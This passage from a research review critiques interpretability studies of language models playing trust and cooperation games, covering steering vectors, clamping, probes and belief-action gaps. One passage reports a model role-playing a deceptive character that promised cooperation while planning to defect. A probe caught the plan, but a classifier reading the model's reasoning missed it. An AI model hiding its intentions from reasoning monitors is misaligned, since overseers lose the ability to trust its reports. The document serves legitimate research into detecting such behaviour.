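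This pattern is close to what would happen if the injections did nothing, so it does not show that they changed how gender affects giving. Without steering, the estimated gender effect was 0.211, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.153 to 0.575, which implies a standard error of about 0.19. If the true effect were 0.211 and Ma had repeated the unsteered experiment many times, about 20 percent of the repeats would have given a significant result, nearly all of them positive.

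Ma's method also removes most of what makes a gender vector specific to gender. Write *g* for the gender vector and *d* for the difference in activations between trials in which the model gave $10 and trials in which it gave nothing. Ma injected only the part of *g* that lies along *d*:

projection of *g* onto *d* = [(*g* · *d*) / (*d* · *d*)] *d*.

The expression in square brackets is a single number, so the injected vector is a multiple of *d*. Applying the same method to age would inject the same direction at a different strength. Applying it to trust would push the model directly towards giving or keeping money, so any effect would show that the decision direction works, not that trust affects the decision.

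### Trust, good faith and the colour green

In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) steered a feature labelled "trust" in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model and a partner each choose project green or project blue. Each earns $5 if both choose green and $3 if both choose blue. If they choose differently, the player who chose blue earns $7 and the other earns nothing. Green is the cooperative choice, but blue pays more in any single round whatever the partner does.

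Chojnacki gave Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, all 64 possible histories of three rounds and recorded the probability that it would choose blue in the fourth. Steering the trust feature one way gave an average probability of 47 percent, and steering it the other way gave 50 percent. Some other features had much larger effects in Gemma-2B, in another small Gemma model and in Llama 3 8B.

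| Feature | Model | Average chance of defecting under the two directions of steering | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Gemma-2B | 47% and 50% | 3 points |
| Sacrifice | Gemma-2B | 22% and 69% | 47 points |
| The word "green" | Gemma-2B | 23% and 95% | 72 points |
| Environment | Gemma 2 2B | 34% and 84% | 50 points |
| Good or bad faith | Llama 3 8B | 47% and 75% | 28 points |

It isn't clear whether adding the good-faith feature raises or lowers defection. The article's text reports 47 percent defection when the feature is added, but its table reports 75 percent. The two figures for trust are also swapped between the text and the table. Chojnacki presents good faith as a way to make agents more cooperative, so the direction of the effect matters a good deal.

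The trust feature may have failed because it responds to mentions of trust and was not active on the game's prompt. The prisoner's dilemma is also an awkward test of trust, because a player who cares about money has no reason to cooperate this round even if sure that the partner will. Trust gives such a player a reason to cooperate only if the player expects that cooperating now will lead the partner to cooperate later.

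The project labels could explain some of the large effects. The cooperative project was called "green", and the feature for the word "green" changed the choice by 72 points, more than any moral concept in the table. The label might also explain why an environment feature affected cooperation in both Gemma and Llama models, which Chojnacki found surprising, because English speakers often call environmentally friendly projects "green". Swapping the two colours would show whether the environment feature increases cooperation or just makes the models choose the project called "green".

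Other studies that steer models in games come no closer to testing trust. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) steers personality traits in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Steering LLMs for Multi-agent Decision-making using Representation Learning*, Huh and Mohapatra learn steering vectors from records of agents interacting and report better results in a range of cooperative and competitive games.

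### A late turn towards cooperation

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, studied the internals of models playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, meaning the only outcome in which neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. Over 50 rounds, however, two players who always cooperate earn 150 points each, compared with 50 each for two who always defect.

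The researchers measured how far a pair's play was from this equilibrium. When both players cooperate in a fraction *p* of rounds, the distance is

√(*p*² + *p*² + *p*² + *p*²) = 2*p*,

so it is 0 if they always defect and 2 if they always cooperate. Playing against copies of themselves and answering with a single word, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B scored exactly 2. Llama-3-8B scored 0.04, which means it defected in about 98 percent of rounds. When one of the larger models played against Llama-3-8B, both defected in almost every round. The larger models therefore did respond to a partner's conduct, even though they always cooperated with one another.

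Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the logit lens to follow the choice through the network. This method converts the activations at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last one. The researchers compared the probabilities of "Cooperate" and "Defect" on 50 prompts in which both players had defected in every previous round.

In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the readings gave Defect the higher probability through layer 23. The probability of Cooperate then rose sharply to 0.952 at layer 30 and fell to 0.393 at the final layer. In Llama-3-70B, it also rose sharply in the late layers, to 0.970, but ended at 0.821. In Qwen2.5-72B, it fell to 0.131 in the middle layers, jumped to 0.970 and ended at 0.589. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos interpret the late rise as a "cooperative override" that the final layer corrects to varying degrees.

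They found no small group of components responsible for the surge. Switching off the five attention heads in Llama-3-8B that attended most to the opponent's past moves changed the final reading by only 0.041. In a separate analysis with an older set of prompts, Llama-3-8B before it was trained to follow instructions had an even stronger surge and no final correction, so training the model to be a helpful assistant probably did not create its tendency to cooperate.

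The early readings are weaker evidence that the model first computes the equilibrium. Intermediate activations are not yet in the form that the final layer converts into words, so an early preference for Defect may mean little. With neutral action names, the shape of the curve depended on which name the prompt listed first, not on the payoffs.

### Setting the direction to a fixed value

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also changed Llama-3-8B's choice using a direction saved from an earlier extraction. Subtracting five times this direction at layers 20, 22 and 24 raised the probability of Defect from 0.607 to 0.995. Adding ten times the direction raised the probability of Cooperate to 0.821, but it also began to damage the model's writing.

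Clamping caused less damage. It replaces the component of the activations along a direction with a fixed value and leaves everything else as it was. If *v* is a direction of length 1, the new activations are

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *cv*,

where *c* is the chosen value. The researchers clamped layer 22 at the last token of the prompt. As they raised *c* from −30 to +30 in 20 steps, the probability of Cooperate rose at every step, from 0.000 to 0.925, and the text stayed fluent.

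This shows that the direction can control the choice, but not that it normally does. Setting *c* to 0, which removes the component, gave a 0.389 probability of Cooperate, almost the same as without intervention. Either the component was already near zero on these prompts, or the model's ordinary choice barely depended on it.

The researchers then tried to find the direction again by computing new vectors from three fresh sets of prompts. The new vectors were nearly parallel to one another (cosine similarities of at least 0.978) but almost perpendicular to the saved vector (absolute cosine similarities of at most 0.016). The table compares the effects of clamping along each of these vectors and along three random directions. Without clamping, the probability of Cooperate was 0.393.

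| Direction | Probability of Cooperate at *c* = −30 | At *c* = +30 |
|---|---|---|
| Saved direction | 0.000 | 0.925 |
| New direction A | 0.048 | 0.081 |
| New direction B | 0.020 | 0.506 |
| New direction C | 0.034 | 0.206 |
| Random direction 1 | 0.786 | 0.111 |
| Random direction 2 | 0.039 | 0.064 |
| Random direction 3 | 0.858 | 0.038 |

The new directions failed to produce reliable cooperation under clamping, but they still affected the probability. Clamping along A, for instance, cut it to below 0.1 at both ends, while an inert direction would have left it near 0.393. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos nevertheless describe the new directions as nearly inert and conclude that the saved direction is special.

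The random directions are a bigger problem for the conclusion. The sign of a random direction is arbitrary, so only the size of the change in probability matters, not whether it rises or falls as *c* increases. The third random direction changed the probability by 0.82, not much less than the 0.925 for the saved direction. Clamping to 30 or −30 seems to disturb the model enough to change this choice along many directions. The steady rise across 20 values is still evidence for the saved direction, but a fair comparison would test the random directions at the same 20 values.

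We also can't be sure what the saved direction represents. It came from the usual method of subtracting averages, but the same method consistently gives a different direction on the current prompts. If a trust direction behaved like this, two labs using the same method with different prompts could get unrelated vectors and reach opposite conclusions about whether trust drives a model's choices.

Results from a second game, the stag hunt, suggest that the direction does not represent trust. Two players who both choose Stag get 4 points each. A player who chooses Hare gets 3 points whatever the other does, and a player who chooses Stag alone gets nothing. Stag is therefore worth more on average only if the partner will choose it with a probability above three quarters. More trust in the partner should make a player more likely to choose Stag, but adding the saved direction pushed Llama-3-8B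 towards Hare.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos count this as evidence that the direction transfers between games, since its effect was fairly consistent and did not depend on the word "Defect". The result does reasonably support the claim that the direction can steer choices in both games. But a vector that makes the model cooperate more in one game and choose the safe option more often in another cannot be a general measure of willingness to rely on a partner.

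### Replacing Cooperate and Defect with Circle and Square

The words for the two actions mattered more than the payoffs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed the prompt step by step. They first removed a statement of the equilibrium, then removed the name of the game, then changed the payoffs while preserving the equilibrium, and finally replaced Cooperate and Defect with Circle and Square. The table shows how often the first player cooperated when models played against copies of themselves.

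| Version of the game | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name removed | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name removed, new payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models almost always cooperated when the prompt used the word "Cooperate". With neutral labels, they cooperated only 36 to 52 percent of the time, and the rate varied widely between runs. They cooperated even less, at most 39 percent of the time, in six randomly generated dilemmas with the same neutral labels. Llama-3-8B defected in almost every round when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma, but in only about half when the name was removed and the payoffs stayed the same. Its apparent skill at finding the equilibrium may therefore have come partly from recognising a famous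 game.

The late surge in Llama-3-8B also depended on the labels, appearing in every version that used the words Cooperate and Defect. When the labels were Circle and Square, the reading peaked at layer 8 and then fell steadily. With neutral labels, the final reading mostly favoured whichever action the players had repeated in the history.

The researchers conclude that the words trigger the override. They base this on the models' play and the layer readings, and do not report clamping with neutral labels. Clamping the saved direction might still control a choice between Circle and Square, even though the usual surge is missing with those labels. If clamping did not affect that choice, that would be stronger evidence that the direction acts on the vocabulary of cooperation.

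### Does the final reading predict how models play?

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report that the final layer readings rank three models in the same order as their actual cooperation in games where the models reasoned step by step before answering. They use these games because the prompts for the layer readings also ask for such reasoning. But the order in their own results is different.

| Model | Final reading for Cooperate | Distance from equilibrium | Approximate cooperation rate |
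|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.393 | 0.04 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.589 | 0.29 | 15% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.821 | 0.00 | 0% |

The cooperation rates follow from the formula 2*p*, assuming that both players cooperated equally often. By Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's definition, full cooperation is a distance of 2, and Llama-3-70B's distance of 0.00 means that both players defected in practically every round. Their section on layer readings mistakenly describes this result as "full cooperation", though elsewhere they correctly describe it as play close to equilibrium. The contradiction remains in the latest version.

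When the readings are interpreted correctly, the model with the strongest cooperative reading cooperated least, and the rank correlation between reading and cooperation is −0.5 instead of 1. Either correlation would be weak evidence with only three models, because three items fall into a given order by chance one time in six.

The readings match the models' choices better in the games where they answered in one word. In those games, Llama-3-8B had the lowest reading and was the only one of the three models that defected. One explanation is that the reading reflects a model's inclination before it reasons, and that reasoning then changes Llama-3-70B's choice. This would also explain why Llama-3-70B always cooperated when it had to answer immediately.

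Even with that explanation, the reading is not a general predictor, because it also missed large changes within a single model. In the four versions of the game that used the words Cooperate and Defect, Llama-3-8B's final reading stayed between 0.359 and 0.393, while its cooperation in one-word games ranged from 2 to 100 percent. Some mismatch is unsurprising, since the prompts for the readings asked for reasoning and lacked the chat formatting used in the games. But a monitor that relied on this reading would have made nearly the same forecast whether the model almost always defected or always cooperated.

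## Do models act on what they represent about a partner?

Language models often play games worse than the information in their activations would allow. Trust depends partly on what one expects someone else to do, and several recent studies compare models' expectations of other players with the models' actions in card games, guessing games and the prisoner's dilemma. They find that the two are only loosely connected, and that the connection can be the opposite of what one would expect. For example, a model that becomes sure its partner will cooperate may start to exploit that partner. None of these experiments uses the trust game or measures trust itself.

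### Best-responding to a belief

Suppose a model can either rely on a partner or do a job alone. Relying pays 9 points if the partner does its share and 1 point if it doesn't. Working alone pays 5 points either way. If the model believes that the partner will do its share with probability *q*, relying is worth

9*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 8*q*

points on average, which is more than 5 when *q* is above one half. A player best-responds to a belief by choosing the action with the highest expected payoff under that belief. At *q* = 0.7, relying is worth 6.6 points, so the best response is to rely.

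If a model with this belief relies on the partner only 40 percent of the time, its expected score under that belief is 0.4 × 6.6 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.64 points. This is 0.96 points below the expected score from always relying on the partner, and that difference is one way to measure a belief-action gap. If the true probability is 0.6, relying is worth 5.8 points and is still the better choice. A rough estimate can therefore support nearly perfect play, as long as it falls on the right side of the threshold.

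### Decoded beliefs and stated beliefs

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for this kind of gap in three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They used three kinds of game, and in each the model has to infer something hidden.

- **Matrix games.** The model and an opponent each choose A or B. The prompt gives the payoffs and the moves in up to 30 earlier rounds. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability that the prompt does not reveal.
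- **Poker.** Three copies of a model each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The hidden variable is another player's card.
- **The Chameleon.** Three of four players know a secret word, and each player gives a one-word clue. The fourth player, the chameleon, tries to blend in and guess the word, while the others try to identify the chameleon.

The researchers trained linear probes on the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model names its action. The probes learned to predict true values, such as the opponent's actual probability of choosing A. For comparison, they asked the model for the same values in a separate query with the same context. They call the probe's output an internal belief and the model's answer a verbal belief.

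Internal beliefs were more accurate than verbal beliefs in four of the five inference tasks: identifying the opponent's strategy, the game's Nash equilibrium, the opponent's card and the chameleon. Verbal beliefs were more accurate only in identifying the secret word. For that task, the researchers compared the activations with the model's own vectors for the candidate words because they had no trained probe.

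The comparison somewhat favours the probes. For the matrix games, a probe was trained on about 2,600 labelled examples, while the model answered without any. Some of the probe's advantage may come from this training rather than from information that the model encodes but does not report. The result still held with different action labels and when the prompt presented the game as a chief executive's business decision.

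The decoded beliefs became less reliable as a game went on. In one version of the matrix game, the prompt describes two possible types of opponent, one that plays A with probability 0.28 and one that plays A with probability 0.63. Each time the opponent plays A, the odds in favour of the second type should rise by a factor of 0.63/0.28 = 2.25, so three As in a row should raise its probability from 50 to 92 percent. Llama's early updates were about the right size, but its later ones were too small. By round 10, the correlation between actual and correct updates had fallen to less than half its initial value. If beliefs about a partner's honesty behave the same way, the model would lose too little confidence in a partner who starts cheating late in a relationship.

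### How much better could the models have played?

To measure the belief-action gap, Sobotka and colleagues calculated what each model would have earned in 1,000 matrix games if it had always chosen the best response to its decoded belief. Llama's own play covered 34.4 percent of the distance between random and perfect play. Best-responding to its decoded belief would have covered 96.2 percent of the remaining distance, bringing the total to about 97.5 percent. Across the three models, this strategy would have raised the expected payoff in about 95 percent of games.

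The 95 percent figure is based on the probabilities that a model gives to both actions, so a model that chooses the better action 99 percent of the time could still gain a little. The figure therefore does not mean that the models almost always preferred the wrong action. A model that did so in 95 percent of games would do much worse than chance, and Llama did better than chance. Sobotka and colleagues report that their conclusion also holds when they count only each model's most likely action, but the 34.4 percent figure gives a better sense of the size of the problem.

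Some of the lost payoff also has nothing to do with beliefs about the opponent. In the researchers' example prompt, action A earns the model 4.2 or 4.4 points, depending on the opponent's move, and action B earns it 9.6 or 7.9, so B is better whatever the opponent does. Because the researchers drew the payoffs at random, one action should be better against both of the opponent's moves in about half of all games. A model that chooses badly in these games has failed to compare the payoffs rather than to act on an expectation. The payoff results combine these games with those in which the belief matters.

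The names of the actions also affected the choices. Llama often gave action A a probability above 0.9 when the decoded belief favoured A, but the probability it gave B when the belief favoured B was lower and varied widely. The preference for the action labelled A remained when the researchers changed the order of the actions. In a delegation task, a model with this bias might appear to trust a partner more just because the option to delegate is labelled A.

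### Changing the belief

Sobotka and colleagues then tested whether changing the decoded belief changes the model's play. They used the probe's weights as a steering vector, for example to push the activations towards the belief that the opponent usually plays A. They compared the steered model's action probabilities with its probabilities when the opponent really did play that way.

In the matrix games, steering moved the probabilities closer to this target in about 70 percent of trials, where chance is 50 percent. In poker, steering gpt-oss towards the belief that an opponent held a higher card worked no better than chance. Steering also stayed near chance in The Chameleon, where the vector came from the method that had performed poorly at reading the secret word.

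These percentages measure how often the play moved in the right direction, not how far it moved. A weak effect could mean that the model makes little use of the belief, or that the probe's weights don't change the belief well. The weights are trained to read a variable, and the best direction for that may not be the best one for changing it.

Writing the decoded belief into the prompt affected the models' choices much more and reduced their preference for the letter A, but it did not reliably raise their payoffs. The models therefore responded more to a belief stated in the text than to the same information in their activations.

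### Does the model use the information?

The probe may extract information that the model never uses. If so, the model has not acted against a belief, because the probe's output was never one of its beliefs.

Sobotka and colleagues reply that their definition of an internal belief does not assume that the model uses it. They set out to measure how much available information goes unused. They add that the model can easily reach this information, since each component that reads the activations begins with a linear operation, the same kind a linear probe performs. The payoff calculation also involves no steering, so it does not depend on having found the right direction. The models also failed to best-respond to the beliefs they stated in words, which do not depend on a probe.

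This reply supports the claim that the models play worse than the available information allows, but it does not show that they form an estimate of the opponent and then ignore it. In a control experiment with Llama, a simple linear predictor trained directly on the payoffs and past moves in the prompt predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, because the strategy is close to the share of As in the history. The activations might therefore contain only a record of past moves, which the probe has learned to add up. If so, the model never formed a belief about the opponent that it could have acted on.

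By contrast, the control predictor did no better than chance on the Nash equilibrium and the opponent's type, while the probe did clearly better, so the model must have computed something beyond the raw history. But the payoff calculation uses beliefs about the opponent's strategy, and the evidence of such computation is weakest for that variable.

Another experiment suggests that good play may not depend on the decoded belief. Probes had the most trouble identifying the model's opponent when the two possible opponents differed only in their payoffs. Yet Llama chose the best response to the true opponent 94 percent of the time, more often than in easier versions where the probes worked better. The researchers suggest that the model may have chosen its action directly from the past moves and payoffs, without identifying the opponent's type.

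Sobotka and colleagues also found that the models' own verbal beliefs were easier to decode from the activations than the truth was. A probe trained on a model's own expectations, including its mistakes, may therefore be more useful than one trained on the truth for predicting whether the model will rely on someone.

A probe can also target the model's choice directly. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studied Gemma-3-12B playing a deceptive character in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model promised to cooperate in 1,261 rounds but intended to do so in only 25 of them. A probe perfectly separated those 25 rounds from the rest, while a classifier that read the model's private reasoning did no better than chance. But the probe read the activations as the model declared its action, when it had probably already decided.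 The probe detected the model's plan to betray its partner rather than its expectation of what the partner would do.

### Does reasoning narrow the gap?

Models seem to act more consistently with their beliefs when they write out their reasoning first, though their actions do not always improve. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b in a small maze where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. There was no partner, and the model could see the whole maze. They used probes to read the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door.

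The researchers also inferred from the model's choices how much it valued each position. As in the example of the partner and the job, the gap was the difference in expected value, under the decoded belief, between the best action and the one the model took. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned.

The decoded beliefs were less precise after reasoning. On positions it had not seen in training, the probe identified the model's exact location 34.8 percent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 percent afterwards. This may be partly because the earlier reading came from the end of the prompt, just after the map, while the later one came from the end of the reasoning, which could be thousands of tokens further on.

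The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because it depends on the inferred values. The inferred values predicted only 29.2 percent of the model's immediate actions, barely more than the 25 percent expected from guessing among four directions, and 45.2 percent of its actions after reasoning. The gap may therefore have shrunk partly because the model's values were inferred more accurately.

Three decisions show the gap without probes or inferred values. In each, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, in a separate query, that the way was blocked. Okcu and colleagues picked these from a set of failures, so the cases don't show how common such errors are.

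The written reasoning strongly influenced the action. When the researchers gave the model reasoning written for a different situation, it usually preferred the action that suited that situation. Adding one sentence that recommended the model's second choice changed its preference in every case where it had been less than 70 percent sure of the action it would eventually take, and in 62.5 percent of cases where it had been at least 95 percent sure. Steering the activations towards a target action produced that action only 3.6 percent of the time, no more often than a random vector did. These edits targeted the action rather than the model's beliefs about the maze, so they do not test whether beliefs affect actions.

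### Identifying a partner while reasoning

In a second study, *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube tracked a model's beliefs about its opponent through its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B played 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each lasting 30 rounds, against five simple programs. One always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. Tit-for-tat copied the model's previous move, and the grim program cooperated until the model first defected, then defected in every later round. The prompt showed only the last ten rounds and gave a 70 percent chance of another round.

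After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers interrupted with two multiple-choice questions, one about which kind of opponent the model faced and one about what it would do, and recorded the probability of each possible answer. The beliefs they measured therefore come from forced answers rather than from a probe in the middle of the network.

Changes in belief tended to come before changes in the intended action, especially against opponents that were easy to identify. Against the program that always cooperated, the model's belief typically settled 40 percent of the way through the reasoning, and its action settled at 98 percent. In the maze experiment, the preferred action settled about halfway through, but the two studies define settling differently. Okcu and colleagues looked for the point at which the top choice stopped changing, and Tirapongprasert and colleagues for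 the point at which the probabilities reached their final values.

The next table shows how reasoning changed the model's answers. The best action against tit-for-tat is to cooperate, and the chance of defecting against it is one minus the reported chance of cooperating.

| Opponent | Correctly identified before reasoning | After | Chance of defecting before reasoning | After | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
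| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% | Defect |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% | Defect |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% | Defect |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 29% | 65% | Cooperate |

Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that reasoning usually helps the model identify its opponent and choose well. But reasoning made the model more likely to defect against all four programs, which looks like an improvement wherever defecting is the best action. Against the random program, the model chose well but rarely identified its opponent. A general shift towards defection would explain much of the improvement, even if the model's beliefs about its particular opponent had no effect on its choices.

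Beliefs do seem to matter against tit-for-tat, where the model was more likely to cooperate when it had identified the program correctly. In 94.6 percent of the rounds that it ended with the wrong answer, it had held the right one earlier. The model expressed less doubt as the game went on, whether or not it was right. Some of its errors were hard to avoid, because after ten rounds of mutual defection the visible history is the same for tit-for-tat as for a program that always defects.

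Evidence from commercial models also suggests the gap can shrink. Sobotka and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning and compared its play with its stated beliefs. Choosing the best response to those beliefs would have raised its expected payoff in 8.5 percent of games with two actions and in 28.1 percent of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, stated more accurate beliefs in most tasks and showed little preference for particular letters. But the payoff comparison covers only GPT-5.4 mini, so it does not show how much reasoning would narrow the remaining gap.

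### Failing to infer or failing to use

*Beyond Successful Play* places the main difficulty at an earlier step. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had models play repeated hide-and-seek, in which the seeker wins if both players choose the same one of two options and the hider wins otherwise. Some opponents were programs that learned from the model's moves and tried to predict its next one. The researchers knew exactly what each program expected at every point.

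GPT-5.4 struggled to infer these expectations from the history but used them well when they were supplied. Its estimates of what the opponent expected had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for always answering 0.5. When the researchers gave it the correct expectations, it chose the best action in 52 of 54 decisions (96.3 percent), up from 36 (66.7 percent).

Sobotka and colleagues found nearly the opposite in open models, whose activations contained good information that the models used poorly. The opponents explain part of the difference. A model can understand a matrix-game opponent with a fixed strategy by counting its moves, while a hide-and-seek opponent changes its play in response to the model. The right action is also easier to work out in hide-and-seek, where the model only has to match or avoid the opponent's more likely move. In a matrix game, it has to weigh four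 payoffs.

The studies also used different measurements. Xie, Zhao and Wilson had no access to GPT-5.4's activations and relied on its stated estimates, which may understate what a probe could find. The studies are therefore compatible. A model may be poor at inferring what an adaptive partner will do and also fail to use what it has inferred about a simple one.

Better play is also weak evidence of better beliefs about an opponent. Xie, Zhao and Wilson fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good moves, and its scores improved in both roles against the learning program used in training. In a small test on six recorded games, the fine-tuned model's estimates of what its opponents expected were still worse than a constant guess. The model may have learned useful patterns of play without learning to track its opponent.

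In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) found problems at both steps. They tested three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters in five games with hidden information, such as simple forms of poker. For each decision, they asked the model separately for an action and for its beliefs about what the opponent was hiding. The stated beliefs differed from the correct ones for a near-optimal opponent by 0.25 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 means identical probabilities and 1 means no overlap.

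The models' actions were best responses to their own stated beliefs 39 to 53 percent of the time, compared with 36 to 38 percent for random choices. Kingston and colleagues note that a model may have acted on a different belief from the one it later stated. In 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where a near-optimal player would vary its action, the model's action never changed with the situation. Kingston and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 correctly predicted that its opponent would alternate between two moves but failed to adjust its own play. The role-playing models in Mannekote and colleagues' study showed a similar mismatch between stated beliefs and actions, although those beliefs were about the characters they played rather than a partner.

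### When expecting cooperation leads to defection

Even a model that acts perfectly on its beliefs may not cooperate with a partner it expects to cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B played had the same payoffs as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's version: 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector, whose partner gets nothing. Suppose the model expects its partner to cooperate with probability *q*, whatever the model does. Cooperating is then worth 3*q* points on average, and defecting is worth 5*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*. The gain from defecting is

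(1 + 4*q*) − 3*q* = 1 + *q*.

The expected gain from defecting rises with the probability the model assigns to its partner cooperating, from 1 point when the partner is certain to defect to 2 points when the partner is certain to cooperate.

The model's play against the program that always cooperated fits this calculation. In the first ten rounds, it gave an average probability of 0.65 to the correct opponent and 0.60 to defecting. In the last ten, the averages were 1.00 and 0.98. In one game, the model cooperated for seven rounds, defected in the eighth and never cooperated again. The model had been asked what would best serve its long-run interest, so it was roughly following its instructions.

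The incentives are different when a partner's cooperation depends on the model's own conduct. With a 70 percent chance of another round, cooperating with tit-for-tat in every round earns 3/(1 − 0.7) = 10 points on average. Defecting in every round earns 5 points at first and 1 point in each later round, or about 7.3 in total. Even after both players have defected, returning to cooperation earns an average of 7 points, despite scoring nothing in the first round, compared with 3.3 for continuing to defect. To maximize its points, a model that believes its partner is "cooperative" should therefore defect if the partner would tolerate being cheated, but cooperate if the partner would retaliate as tit-for-tat does.

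In the trust game, by contrast, expecting a partner to return more money always makes sending more attractive to a player who wants to earn as much as possible. A steering vector that raised a model's expectation of good behaviour could therefore increase the amount it sends in a trust game but reduce its cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. This is another reason we cannot infer how a model would act from Sun and Zhang's expectation vectors, which changed what the model predicted others would give.

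A model can also send more money while expressing less trust. The antisocial version of Qwen3-32B that Kumar and colleagues trained scored lower for trust on questionnaires than the prosocial version. Yet both versions sent more than the original model when they had no record of the partner's behaviour.

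## How can one test whether a trust direction causes a choice?

To show that a trust direction causes choices, researchers would need to learn it from texts that don't involve games, show that it predicts what a model does in new tasks, and then change it while the model decides. The change should affect the model's reliance on a partner more than its gifts or gambles with the same payoffs. Methods for each step already exist in interpretability research and experimental economics, but no study seems to have combined them for trust.

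### Learning the direction

The researchers begin with pairs of short texts that differ only in how reliable someone has been. In one pair, the model reads that it will use the work of Dana, who checks invoices. The first text says that 19 of her last 20 checks were right, and the second says that 11 were. In both texts, her tone and request are the same and her latest check was right. Because the model will use her work, any trust involved is the model's own rather than a character's.

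Half of the pairs should count errors instead of successes (1 in 20 against 9 in 20). Otherwise the direction might only track how large the numbers are. Dana should also be polite in half of the pairs and curt in the rest, so the researchers can check whether the direction responds to politeness. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) used a similar design to separate a text's style of moral reasoning from its verdict. In three models, each of the two resulting directions correlated above 0.85 with its intended feature and below 0.06 with the other.

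The trust direction *v* is the average difference in activations between the reliable and unreliable versions, rescaled to length 1. The researchers record the activations *h* at the end of the description, before any question or answer options appear, so the direction cannot encode the answer names.

Researchers then check what the direction measures. High accuracy alone means little, because a probe can succeed for trivial reasons. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a probe that could tell spatial puzzles from logic puzzles at every depth of a model because one set used words like "left" and the other used words like "True". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reviews a common safeguard, which is to train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If this second probe is almost as accurate, the first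 probe's accuracy reflects its flexibility.

A stricter check is to edit the text and see whether the reading changes as it should. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, calls this strong decodability. To apply it to trust, researchers would take a new text, change the partner's record from 11 to 19 successes and check that the reading rises. They would also change only the partner's tone and check that the reading stays about the same.

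Before running any games, researchers fix the direction, layer, tokens and strengths they will use. They can choose these using practice questions about which of two sources to believe. How cleanly the positive and negative example texts separate shouldn't guide the choice. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that, across 50 behaviours, this separation explained only 0.2 percent of the variation in how well steering worked.

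### Predicting choices in new tasks

The next step uses trust games and delegation tasks with new partners, stakes and wording. The model's choices must first depend on a partner's record, for example by delegating to reliable partners more often than to unreliable ones. If the model delegates equally often to both, reliability has no effect for a trust direction to explain.

For each prompt, the researchers record the direction's value, *s* = *h* · *v*, before the model chooses. In a separate query, they ask how far the model trusts the partner. They also train a predictor that sees only the text of the prompt. Then they fit this formula on some tasks and test it on others:

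log odds of delegating = *a* + *b* × (text prediction) + *c* × (stated trust) + *d* × *s*.

The log odds are the logarithm of the probability of delegating divided by the probability of not delegating. If predictions for new tasks are no worse without the last term, the direction adds no predictive information beyond the text and the model's own statement.

The comparison between the probe and the text predictor has to be fair. A model computes its activations from the prompt, so a powerful enough text predictor could match any probe applied before the answer. Researchers should therefore train the text predictor on the same examples as the probe, and compare both with a simple predictor that sees only the partner's record, the stakes and any instruction to play a role.

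A direction that predicts a choice poorly may still influence it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a vision model that counts objects. In the middle layers, the activations for the objects influenced the model's answer, although probes could decode the count from them only weakly. In the final layer, probes could decode the count well from the same positions, but changing those activations did not affect the answer. Researchers should therefore intervene on a trust direction whether or not it predicts choices well.

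### Adding, clamping and ablating

Researchers can add the trust direction to the model's activations and see whether the model delegates more. If it does, adding the direction can change the choice. The choices the model makes without this intervention may still depend on something else, since Venkatesh and Kurapath showed that many different vectors can have the same effect on behaviour.

A direction can also have the effect its name suggests in one setting but not in another. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tested a direction for moral content in 14 models. When the models had to say what kind of matter something was, adding the direction raised the probability of moral words by 6 to 39 percentage points. When they had to judge actions, adding it generally lowered their evaluations of both moral and non-moral cases. A trust direction might similarly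 make a model talk about trust without making it rely on anyone in particular.

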